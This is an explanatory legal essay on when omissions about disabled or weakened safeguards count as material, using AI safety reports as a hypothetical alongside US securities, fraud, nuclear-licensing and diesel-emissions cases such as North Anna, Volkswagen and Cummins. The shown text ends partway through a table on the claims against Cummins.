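# What counts as a material fact when AI developers disclose disabled or weakened safeguards

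## What makes a fact material, and when silence misleads

An AI developer truthfully states in a safety report that a filter on its model blocks instructions for making weapons. The developer does not mention that it switched the filter off for one group of users several months earlier.

Nothing in that report is false, but a regulator who reads it will probably believe that the filter covers everyone. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on rules that are mostly much older than AI, and nearly all of them rest on materiality. A fact is *material* when it could reasonably affect the decision of the investor, consumer or regulator who receives a statement. Courts in the United States developed this idea in disputes over mergers, citizenship papers and medical bills. They did not settle on one formula, and how much a fact has to matter depends on who is deciding and what they are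 deciding.

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a system. A human backstop is a person whom the company expects to notice a failure and step in when the technical safeguards do not. Developers describe these protections in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A system card that listed every adjusted setting would be unreadable, so the developer has to choose what to leave out. The law of materiality is largely about which omissions mislead.

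### Investors

The best-known test of materiality comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder's family and put five of its own people on TSC's ten-member board. It then proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets, paying TSC's shareholders in National preferred shares and warrants (rights to buy National shares later at a fixed price). The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement asking for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the statement left out.

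In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as too low an appeals court's standard that treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Court reasoned that managers afraid of being sued over any omission would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", and shareholders would make worse decisions. Under the Court's own test, the person suing must show a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the omitted fact important in deciding how to vote. The test is often summarized as whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The fact must have been likely to carry real weight in the shareholder's decision, but the person suing does not have to prove that it would have changed any votes.

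Whether an omitted fact is material depends on the rest of the mix, so a fact that adds little to a full report can be material in a thin one. Northway complained that the proxy statement did not say that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court would not call that omission material without a trial, because the statement already disclosed the 34% stake, the five directors, and the jobs those directors held at National. But the Court added in a footnote that if the companies had left out the stake and the five directors, the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law, whether or not National actually controlled TSC.

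Northway's other complaint was about price. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank considered the deal fair, partly because of a "substantial premium" over the market price. At the prices printed in the document, the owner of a TSC common share worth $13.25 would receive securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22%. But the bank had valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each instead of their market price of $5.25, which alone reduced the premium to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's shares had risen on news of the deal, and that at early October prices the premium was 14% even with the warrants at the lower value. The Court left for trial whether shareholders would have been misled into expecting 22%, and whether the difference between 22% and 14% was material. A premium of 14% may well be "substantial", so the phrase could be true and still lead a reader to expect the wrong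 figure.

*TSC Industries* concerned facts that already existed. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach to events that were only possible. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was talking with Combustion Engineering when it made at least two of the denials. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, saying the denials had kept the price down. The trial court ruled for Basic because the talks were not yet reasonably certain to produce an agreement. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement for materiality and held that a judge or jury must weigh the probability that the event will happen against its significance for the company.

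Suppose a company worth $100 million is in merger talks with a 10% chance of success, and a merger would add $60 million to its value. Multiplying probability by magnitude gives $6 million, or 6% of the company's value. The same company has a 90% chance of winning a routine order worth $200,000, which comes to $180,000, or less than 0.2%. The merger talks weigh more than thirty times as much as the order, even though the merger is far less likely to happen.

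NYU Law's summary of *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the test as multiplying an event's probability by its magnitude. This slightly simplifies the ruling, in which the Court wrote of balancing the two and left the result to the facts of each case. No set percentage makes a risk material. Still, under this reasoning, a company cannot dismiss a failure as immaterial merely because it is unlikely. If the harm would be large enough, a reasonable person may want to know about even a one-in-a-hundred chance of it.

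### Government agencies

An official who reads a company's statement is usually applying a legal standard to decide something, such as whether an applicant qualifies or a plant is safe enough to run. For statements to officials, courts use a test of materiality that grew out of the law of perjury.

Juozas Kungys came to the United States in 1948 and became a citizen in 1954. In 1982 the government sued to take his citizenship away. It alleged that he had taken part in the mass killing of Lithuanian civilians in 1941, but the trial court found the evidence insufficient. The government also relied on false statements in his immigration papers, and Kungys admitted that he had wilfully lied about when and where he was born.

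In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988), Justice Scalia wrote that a misrepresentation is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the official decision or is capable of influencing it. The government does not have to show that the misrepresentation would probably have led to a wrong decision, or even that the truth would probably have prompted an investigation. Scalia thought it would make little difference if the chance of an investigation and the chance that it then turned something up were 30% each, or 9% combined.

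Kungys nevertheless won on this point. Scalia and two other justices considered what officials would have done had they known his true date and place of birth. No one had shown that either fact bore on his fitness for citizenship, or that it would predictably have led officials to another fact that did. The appeals court had reasoned that the truth would have conflicted with his earlier visa papers and so aroused suspicion. Scalia rejected that reasoning because materiality depends on the importance of the hidden fact itself, and repeating a trivial lie does not make it material. He cited an older case in which a man could lose his citizenship for giving his occupation as "real estate" when it was more accurately "bootlegging".

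The same definition now applies in much of US criminal law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), prosecutors had charged a man with making false statements on federal housing loan documents, under the general statute against lying to the federal government. Both sides accepted the *Kungys* wording but disagreed about who should apply it. The trial judge had decided the question himself, and the Court held that it belonged to the jury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Neder v. United States* brief recounts that the Court later read a materiality requirement into the mail, wire and bank fraud statutes, using the definition from *Gaudin*. On perjury, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1748. Elements Of Perjury* tells prosecutors that a statement can be material even if it never influenced the proceeding. The US nuclear regulator applies a similar test, judged from the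 standpoint of a reasonable agency expert.

A much stricter reading came from a case about a mental health clinic. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, received counselling there for several years through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor and disabled people. Only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The nurse who prescribed her medication was presented as a psychiatrist but had no authority to prescribe unsupervised. Rivera reacted badly to the drug, had two seizures and died at 17. Her mother and stepfather sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false or fraudulent claims for federal money. They argued that the clinic had concealed its breaches of the staffing rules in every bill.

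The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), agreed that such bills could be fraudulent, but it called the materiality standard "demanding". The government had argued that a breach is material whenever it would entitle the agency to refuse payment. At the hearing, the government said that if a health contract required American-made staplers, a clinic would commit fraud each time it sent in a bill without mentioning that it used foreign ones. The Court found this position extraordinary and said the False Claims Act was not meant for "garden-variety breaches of contract".

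Whether a requirement is labelled a condition of payment does not decide whether it is material. An agency may apply that label to something it does not really care about. It may also never specify that the guns it orders must shoot, but a supplier of guns that do not shoot will still know that this is material. The Court looked instead at how the agency behaves. If the agency consistently refuses to pay over a certain breach and the company knows this, that is evidence that the requirement is material. If it pays a claim in full with actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. Mann (2016), in *Opinion analysis*, took the ruling to mean that the falsehood must be serious enough that the government would in fact withhold the money. That goes slightly further than the opinion, which treats past payments only as evidence.

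This defence is valuable to a company that has weakened a safeguard by removing it, switching it off, narrowing its scope or making it less sensitive. If the regulator knew about the change and left the product on the market, the company can argue that mentioning the change in its report would have made no difference. The argument depends on actual knowledge, however, and a rumour or vague hint is not enough. It is also unclear how well the reasoning carries over from paying bills to supervising safety. A paying agency mostly pays or refuses, but a safety regulator who learns of a switched-off safeguard can ask for test results, send an inspector or set a deadline. The missing fact could have influenced any of these decisions, even if the regulator would never have ordered the product withdrawn.

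### Consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. A company deceives when it makes a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product. The FTC does not need to find anyone who was actually misled.

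The Commission presumes that certain claims are material, including express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety. A company that advertises a safety feature would therefore have difficulty arguing later that buyers did not care about it. The Commission also considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a claim. For example, it judges a prescription drug advertisement addressed to doctors by how a doctor would understand it. The same sentence could thus be acceptable in a technical report for specialists, who know what a term like "partial coverage" implies, but deceptive on a sales page.

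### Lies, half-truths and silence

These tests measure how much a fact matters, but they do not settle whether the company had to mention it. To decide that, courts look at what the company said, distinguishing false statements from half-truths and pure omissions. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because it leaves out a fact the listener needs to understand it. A pure omission is silence on a subject the speaker has not addressed at all, and it is unlawful only where a rule requires disclosure.

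In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth using the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. It is a pure omission if the child tells his parents nothing, and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert.

Macquarie owned large storage terminals for liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was in decline, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued for fraud. A separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to describe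 known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income, so Moab could plausibly argue that Macquarie had a duty to speak and had kept quiet.

The Court held unanimously that this was not enough. Moab had sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main US rule against securities fraud, which forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the "statements made" misleading. Silence alone does not violate it. The Court contrasted this with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, under which a company can be liable for leaving a required fact out of the registration statement it files before selling shares, even if it said nothing on the subject. Congress had not written similar liability into the law behind Rule 10b-5(b). Investors could still sue Macquarie over an Item 303 violation that turned a statement into a half-truth, and the Securities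 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, could still enforce Item 303 directly.

The securities scholar Langevoort (2025) questions how the law arrived at its strict view of silence, which he traces to *Chiarella v. United States*, a case about insider trading, where buyers and sellers are anonymous and don't communicate. In his account, the Court could have treated insider trading as a special case, but it extended the requirement of a prior duty to speak to companies' public statements in a footnote to *Basic* that the decision did not need. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, worries in *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision* that companies may now prefer to say nothing about troubling subjects and leave analysts to press them for answers.

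That worry is fair where a company can stay silent, but it has less force once the company has published a description of its safeguards. The question then is how much the description implied. *Macquarie* doesn't settle that question, because the Court expressly declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. The older examples collected in the *Escobar* opinion are more useful. A man selling land mentions two new streets that the city may build nearby but leaves out a third, which might cut the property in half. By listing two, he implies that there are no others, or at least none that matter. A job applicant's résumé lists a series of posts followed by "retirement", when the retirement was a prison term for a $12 million bank fraud. The clinic's billing codes in *Escobar* misled in the same way, because anyone told that a social worker had counselled a teenager would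 assume that the social worker was qualified. Universal Health argued that a half-truth must begin by disclosing part of some bad news. The Court disagreed, because a statement containing only good news can also mislead.

A list of safeguards, like the seller's list of streets, can mislead by omission. If a developer names five protections and one of them is off for some users, the reader will assume that all five are working, even if every sentence on the page is true.

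Whether such a half-truth is unlawful depends on the exact words of the statute. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank in 2011, then another $20,000 and another $89,000, for a total of $219,000. After the bank failed, a company collecting its loans for the government sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. Thompson phoned to say that he had no idea where the figure came from and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly making a "false statement" to influence the federal agency that insures bank deposits. He argued that this was not false, because he had indeed borrowed $110,000. The lower courts considered that irrelevant because they read the statute to cover misleading statements too.

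In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back, reasoning that "false" means not true and that a misleading statement can be true. The government had conceded this at the hearing, during a discussion of a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" without adding that 99 of the patients died. Many other statutes forbid statements that are "false or misleading", but Congress left "misleading" out of this one.

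The ruling is narrower than it first appears, because the Court left the lower court to decide whether Thompson had told the truth. The Court also agreed with both sides that context helps to determine whether a statement is false. Thompson's own lawyers accepted that the same reply would have been a lie if someone had asked him "did you borrow $269,000?" A company that answers a regulator's direct question with a selective truth may therefore be making a false statement, even under a law that forbids only false statements. The law firm Cadwalader, in *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability*, expects the decision to affect cases under similar criminal statutes, so the wording of any law on AI safety reports matters. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, forbids misleading statements as well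 as false ones.

### Materiality, the duty to speak and state of mind

A company that hid something important has not necessarily broken the law, because a case can fail on any one of these issues. Kungys lied on purpose in a document that required the truth, but the lie was not shown to be material. Moab could point to a regulation that required disclosure and to a 41% fall in the share price, which suggests that investors cared a great deal about fuel oil. Its claim based on silence still failed, because that regulation did not create a duty under the fraud rule it had sued on.

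The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) held in *United States v. Wells* that a false statement does not have to be material to violate the statute in Thompson's case. Oddly, this means a borrower can commit the crime by telling a trivial lie but not by telling a half-truth, however important it is.

The required state of mind varies just as much from law to law. Rule 10b-5 targets fraud, so an investor must show more than carelessness, but a company can be liable under section 11 even if it was merely negligent. The FTC need not prove that a seller meant to deceive. Under the False Claims Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they know the truth, deliberately avoid learning it or recklessly disregard it, and the government need not prove specific intent to defraud.

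In a large company, the outcome can depend on who knew about a change. An engineer might turn off a monitoring tool in March, and the author of the safety report, unaware of this, might write in June that the tool is running. That statement would be false, and the fact that the tool was off may well be material. But a fraud case would be weak unless someone involved in the report knew about the change or had good reason to check and chose not to. The author's ignorance would be no defence under a law that doesn't require guilty knowledge.

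Suppose instead that the author knew the tool was off but says it never occurred to them that a regulator would care. The Court considered a similar case in *Escobar*, again using the example of guns. A supplier who knows that its guns do not fire cannot defend itself by saying it failed to realise that firing was important. Because any reasonable person would have realised this, the supplier's failure to do so counts as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard under the False Claims Act.

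## The North Anna nuclear plant: omissions judged by a reasonable agency expert

Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought licences to build four nuclear reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County, Virginia. In 1970 a local geology professor told the company's resident engineer that the site had serious faulting. A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and further movement could damage anything built on it. The engineer did not realise that the faulting mattered and did not tell his superiors.

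In a 2011 letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the watchdog group POGO summarised a 1977 Justice Department memo on the case. According to that summary, two more geologists confirmed the 1970 finding, and in 1971 VEPCO's own construction contractor found an extension of the fault where the company planned its second group of reactors. That same year, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, approved construction of the first two reactors. VEPCO's preliminary safety report had not mentioned a fault.

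On April 30, 1973, VEPCO submitted its final safety report for the two North Anna reactors. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the report stated that faulting of the rock at the site was neither known nor suspected. VEPCO had started its own study of the fault about a week earlier.

In May two outside experts warned VEPCO that the fault might force it to redesign or move the reactors. According to POGO's letter, VEPCO's president told his staff to inform the regulator by telephone, "to avoid leaking the information to the general public". The regulator's staff confirmed the fault in June but did not promptly tell the licensing board, the separate panel that held the public hearings. Local newspapers broke the story in August, and a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked for the hearings to be reopened.

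Investigators found that the fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors but was inactive. In 1974 the regulator concluded that it posed no threat to the public, and construction continued. The remaining question was whether VEPCO had broken the law by failing to mention a fault that turned out to be harmless.

### From the licensing board to the court of appeals

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the regulator to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application, and another section allows fines. The Coalition alleged 24 such statements, which the parties agreed to reduce to 19. In September 1975, a licensing board found VEPCO responsible for 12 of them.

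VEPCO argued that it could not have disclosed what its engineer had never passed on. The board held that the company knew whatever its employees had been told, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility whenever its staff or contractors failed to report a problem. VEPCO also said it had believed its statements and had not meant to mislead anyone. The board accepted this but considered it irrelevant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the board reasoned that although a fine cannot deter an innocent act, it can deter ignorance by pushing companies to collect and check their information more carefully.

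The board also held that leaving out a material fact can amount to a false statement. VEPCO argued that a fact is material only if an official relied on the statement, or if the staff would have behaved differently had they known. The board disagreed and asked only whether someone on the staff "would, or should, consider" the fact when forming a conclusion or deciding what to do next.

It fined VEPCO $5,000 for each statement, the maximum for a single violation, for a total of $60,000. It also ordered the company to write a policy on disclosing safety matters, review whether its management could carry it out, and report on its arrangements with contractors. One member, Lester Kornblith, dissented in part. He found only six false statements, because the reporting requirements had changed several times and had not always been clear. But he considered one of the six so serious that he would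 have fined VEPCO $75,000 for it alone.

Both sides appealed. An appeal board within the agency examined two charges based on a consultant's opinion about the site. The NRC, which had by then replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the board's analysis and cleared VEPCO of both. In all, the NRC upheld seven charges, dismissed 12 and set the penalty at $32,500, though its staff had asked for $90,000.

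On the law, however, the NRC largely agreed with the licensing board. A company could be liable without knowing that its statement was false. A fact was material if "a reasonable staff member should consider the information" in doing their job, a standard the NRC equated with the natural-tendency test that courts use for false statements to officials. The NRC also treated omissions just like false assertions. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo the Commission's secretary sent out with a later rule, describes the three omissions the NRC considered. VEPCO had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at the construction hearings, and it had not given the board or the staff its geology consultant's reports.

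VEPCO then went to court, arguing that the NRC had misread section 186 and that the evidence was too weak. The 4th Circuit rejected both arguments in *Virginia Electric and Power Company, Petitioner, v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The judges called the NRC's reading "stringent" but found it consistent with the Act's history and with the agency's duty to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. They also found substantial evidence for all seven false statements.

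The Coalition had also appealed, because it thought the penalty far too mild and feared that the ruling on the consultant would let companies hide behind expert opinion. The court upheld the penalty because nobody claimed that VEPCO had intended to deceive. It also read the consultant ruling narrowly. The consultant had sincerely held the opinion and investigated the site properly. A company that submitted an opinion nobody believed, or that disguised a false statement as an opinion, could not expect the same treatment.

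The weakest part of this reasoning is that it treats silence as a "statement". The NRC thought the phrase "material false statement" could easily cover "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions", and the court accepted its reasons in a short opinion. The Supreme Court has since read similar words more strictly in *Macquarie* and *Thompson*, so a court today might well be less willing to accept the NRC's reading. This matters little for nuclear plants, because the NRC later wrote the duty to disclose into a regulation that doesn't depend on the phrase.

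### Why an expert, and why a harmless fault was material

The Coalition wanted materiality judged by an ordinary reasonable citizen. That would probably have made materiality easier to prove, since most people would want to know about any fault under a reactor. But VEPCO was writing for geologists and engineers who had to review the site independently. An expert knows that many old faults are harmless and can disregard some facts that would alarm the public. An expert may also see a serious problem in a table of rock ages that would mean nothing to a layperson.

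The test also depends on what the expert *should* consider. The actual staff knew of the fault by June 1973 and did little about it, which badly damaged the criminal case. In the memo quoted in POGO's letter, the Justice Department predicted that VEPCO would call nearly the whole regulatory office to testify that they had known and had chosen not to act. The department decided not to prosecute. Under the NRC's civil test, a complacent official does not lower the standard, and the staff's inaction in 1973 could not show that the fault had been unimportant in 1970, before they had heard of it.

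A reasonable geologist who learned of the fault in 1970 would have wanted to know how long it was, where it ran and when it had last moved. The answers turned out to be reassuring, but nobody at the agency could have known that without asking. If only dangerous faults were material, a company would have to judge whether a fault was dangerous before deciding whether to mention it, and the regulator would check only the problems the company already considered serious.

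Delay also does harm even when the final decision is the same. In 1970 the regulator could still have required a different site. By 1975 VEPCO had invested about $600 million at North Anna. By 1977, according to the Justice Department memo, abandoning the site would have been "intolerable" for everyone involved.

The memo portrays VEPCO as less innocent than the court did. According to the memo, the company decided against a voluntary statement about the fault because the regulator might then withhold a construction permit. If that is right, VEPCO itself expected the fact to influence the agency. But the memo is a prosecutor's assessment that no court tested, and POGO was campaigning for tougher review of the plant when it publicised the memo. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider the memo because the NRC had not had it, and decided the case on the agreed basis that VEPCO had believed what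 it wrote.

### The duty to be complete and accurate

In December 1987, the NRC turned the North Anna ruling into a regulation, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9. Paragraph (a) requires information that a company gives the NRC, or must keep on file, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Paragraph (b) requires a company that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety to notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires it to report that information.

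Paragraph (b) applies only to information whose significance the company has recognised. Critics of the draft had complained that "significant" was too vague and that cautious companies would send the agency too much paperwork. The NRC answered that companies had to report only what they themselves saw as important, and did not have to guess what officials would consider material. It would look for objective signs that a company had recognised the information's significance, so the company could not simply deny having done so.

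Applied to North Anna, this paragraph would probably have been weaker than the ruling it replaced. The engineer who heard about the fault in 1970 did not see its significance, so his silence alone might not have broken the rule. Paragraph (a) does not depend on what the writer believed, so it would still cover the inaccurate sentence denying any known or suspected faulting.

The NRC also stopped calling every such violation a "material false statement". Most people take that phrase to mean lying, and the agency thought fear of the label might discourage companies from coming forward. It kept the label for egregious cases, such as a written statement the company knew was false.

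What the NRC would have done with the missing information still matters, mainly in deciding how serious the violation is. Chilk set out the severity scale that the Commission approved with the rule. A violation is normally in the second most serious category if complete information would probably have led the NRC to take regulatory action or a different position. It is normally in the third if the information would probably have led only to reconsideration or a substantial further inquiry, such as an extra inspection. A violation can still fall in the fourth if the information was of more than minor significance. A company that promptly finds and corrects its own error, before the NRC relies on the information or asks about it, will generally face no enforcement action.

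### Changes an operator may make alone

A safety report that is accurate when the company submits it can become inaccurate when someone modifies the plant. The NRC could not review every change, so 10 CFR 50.59 separates changes that an operator may make alone from those that need a licence amendment first. The operator starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, which it must keep up to date. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, including how quickly staff are assumed to react in an emergency.

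Suppose a plant has a backup cooling pump that starts automatically within 30 seconds if the main pump fails. False signals keep starting it, so the operator wants to switch off the automatic start and have someone in the control room start the pump by hand within ten minutes. The automatic start fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a person under pressure would fail to start the pump in time once in 100.

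The regulation's text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers any modification or removal that affects what safety equipment is designed to do or how it is controlled, so it covers this one. If the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, require the automatic start, the operator needs an amendment and the analysis ends there. If they don't, the operator must go through eight criteria:

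| Would the change... | The backup pump |
|---|---|
| cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report? | No, assuming that the pump is only used to respond to accidents. |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions? | Yes. Failure to start in time becomes ten times as likely. |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed? | Possibly, if ten minutes without cooling would let more radioactive material escape. |
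| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an equipment malfunction already analysed? | Possibly, if other equipment would overheat before anyone reacted to the main pump's failure. |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Probably not. |
| make it possible for equipment to malfunction with a new result? | Possibly, if the report never considered a pump that starts too late. |
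| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Only if calculations show, for example, that the fuel's metal casing would get too hot. |
| depart from the report's method of analysis? | Not if the engineers repeat the original calculations. |

A single "yes" is enough, so the operator must get approval before switching off the automatic start. It can argue in its application that having fewer false starts outweighs the higher chance of failure, but it cannot use that argument to avoid applying. The regulation gives no number for "more than a minimal increase", but a tenfold rise would be hard to call minimal.

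If the operator had instead fitted a new motor that was just as fast and reliable, the change would probably have met none of the criteria, and the operator could have made it without an amendment. It would still have had to write an evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary, and to send the NRC a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation within 24 months. The NRC would therefore learn about both changes, but would learn about the new motor only after it was fitted.

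The line between the two groups may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to let operators use calculations of a plant's overall risk to show that an increase is minimal. The NRC's chairman expected the Commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

This could change the answer for the pump. Suppose the main pump fails once in 100 years and, when both pumps fail, a third system prevents damage to the reactor core 999 times in 1,000. With the automatic start switched off, core damage from this cause would be expected once in 10 million years instead of once in 100 million. If the plant's total frequency of core damage is once in 100,000 years, the change raises that total by less than 1%. An operator could then argue that the increase is minimal, even though the backup pump has become ten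 times as likely to fail when needed.

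## Diesel emissions: a duty to list every device that weakens a control

Under the nuclear rules, a company must first judge whether a fact is material or an increase in risk is minimal. US emissions rules leave car and engine makers much less to judge, because the makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of every feature that can change how a vehicle controls its pollution, even features they consider harmless. This approach is called *itemised disclosure*. The rule lists the facts a company must report, so the company does not judge their materiality. Congress later took a similar approach to safety-critical information about aircraft.

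### Auxiliary emission control devices and defeat devices

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms. Injecting a urea solution into the exhaust turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The engine's software controls both processes.

A feature that adjusts such controls is an *auxiliary emission control device*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) against the engine maker Cummins quotes the definition, which covers "any element of design" that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, transmission gear or "any other parameter" in order to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate any part of the emission controls. An element of design can be software, or just the settings a manufacturer chooses for it. A few lines of code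 that reduce or increase urea injection above a certain speed would therefore count.

A *defeat device* is an auxiliary device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The definition does not require an intent to cheat. EPA bans defeat devices unless the federal emissions test already substantially includes those conditions, the device is necessary to protect the vehicle from damage or accident, it does no more than starting the engine requires, or it applies only to emergency vehicles.

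Suppose a pickup truck's software halves exhaust recirculation whenever the air is colder than 10°C, because soot can clog a valve in the cold, and all the federal tests take place in warmer air. The software is an auxiliary device because it senses temperature and adjusts an emission control, so the manufacturer must list it whether or not it is permitted. It also weakens that control on an ordinary winter morning, so it is a defeat device unless an exception applies. The manufacturer can rely on the exception for preventing damage if soot can clog the valve at any temperature below 10°C, but if the valve is at risk only below 0°C, that exception does not justify weakening the control at 5°C.

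### How EPA certifies a vehicle

A manufacturer cannot sell a new vehicle in the United States without a certificate of conformity from EPA. The manufacturer applies for a separate certificate for each model year and each "test group", a set of vehicles with similar engines that must meet the same standards. An authorised representative signs the application and states that the vehicles comply with the regulations.

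The application includes the results of emissions tests, which laboratories run with the vehicle's wheels on rollers. Different tests represent city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving and driving with the air conditioning on. Each follows a fixed sequence, so EPA can compare one vehicle with another. But the sequences are public, so a manufacturer's programmers know exactly what speeds and timings to expect.

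The list of auxiliary devices helps EPA assess what happens outside the tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the manufacturer must state what each device senses and controls, and justify the device's use. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify it in detail and explain why it is not a defeat device. EPA may ask for emissions data on any device used only at high altitude. An older rule in the same code let EPA reject a justification in light of available technology, and then reject the application. For example, if other manufacturers had found a valve that did not clog, EPA could have asked why this truck still needed its cold-weather software.

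EPA can ask these questions only about devices it knows of. If the manufacturer leaves the cold-weather software off the list, the agency sees a truck that passes every test, so it has no particular reason to measure the exhaust at 5°C. It then certifies a truck that differs from the one on sale. The certificate covers only vehicles that match the application "in all material respects", so the manufacturer may be selling uncertified trucks.

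These rules remain in force. EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* page, updated in May 2026, describes the duty to disclose and explain such devices as current. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the definition for cars in August 2026.

### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) recounts that they could not make it both meet the stricter NOx limits and appeal to enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. They wrote software that recognised the published driving sequences used in emissions tests and ran the emission controls properly during a test. On the road the software cut back the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen hid the software from EPA when it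 applied for certificates, and sold about 590,000 model year 2009 to 2016 vehicles that contained it.

Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode and that this was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel's angle to help the software detect when a car was on test rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars, telling regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

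In March 2014, West Virginia University researchers published a study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, showing that some Volkswagens emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. California's air regulator, working with EPA, then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the Justice Department, employees spent more than 18 months blaming innocent mechanical problems and disclosing as little as possible. On September 18, 2015, EPA formally accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act. A week later, the agency announced it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

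In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists as conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the pollution. According to the Department of Justice, the Volkswagen engineer James Liang was sentenced to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to 84.

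The duty to list devices did not prevent the cheating, since a company prepared to cheat on the test will also leave the software off the list. EPA had to learn about the cars from measurements on the road. Materiality also remained part of the criminal case despite the duty. In Liang's plea papers, the U.S. Department of Justice listed the materiality of the false statement or omission as an element of an offence.

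### Cummins

In 2018, during screening introduced after the Volkswagen case, EPA's laboratory noticed inconsistent emissions from new Ram 2500 and 3500 pickup trucks. Cummins supplied the trucks' diesel engines and engine software. The federal government and California sued Cummins in January 2024 and announced a settlement the same day.

The federal complaint covered nearly one million trucks. In more than 630,000 of them, from model years 2013 to 2019, the government alleged that unlisted software weakened the NOx controls in normal driving. Another 330,000 or so, from model years 2019 to 2023, also had unlisted devices. The government said it believed that these did not make the controls less effective or increase emissions. It accused Cummins of breaking the law with both groups, under four separate claims:

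| Claim | Trucks affected | Could a harmless device support the claim? | Maximum penalty for violations after November 2, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling vehicles that no certificate covered | Nearly 1 million | Yes, on the government's reading | $57,617 per truck |
| Selling parts that bypass or disable emission controls | More than 630,000 | No | $5,761 per part |
| Removing or disabling emission controls | More than 630,000 | No | $57,617 per truck |
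| Failing to give EPA required information | Nearly 1 million | Yes | $57,617 per day |

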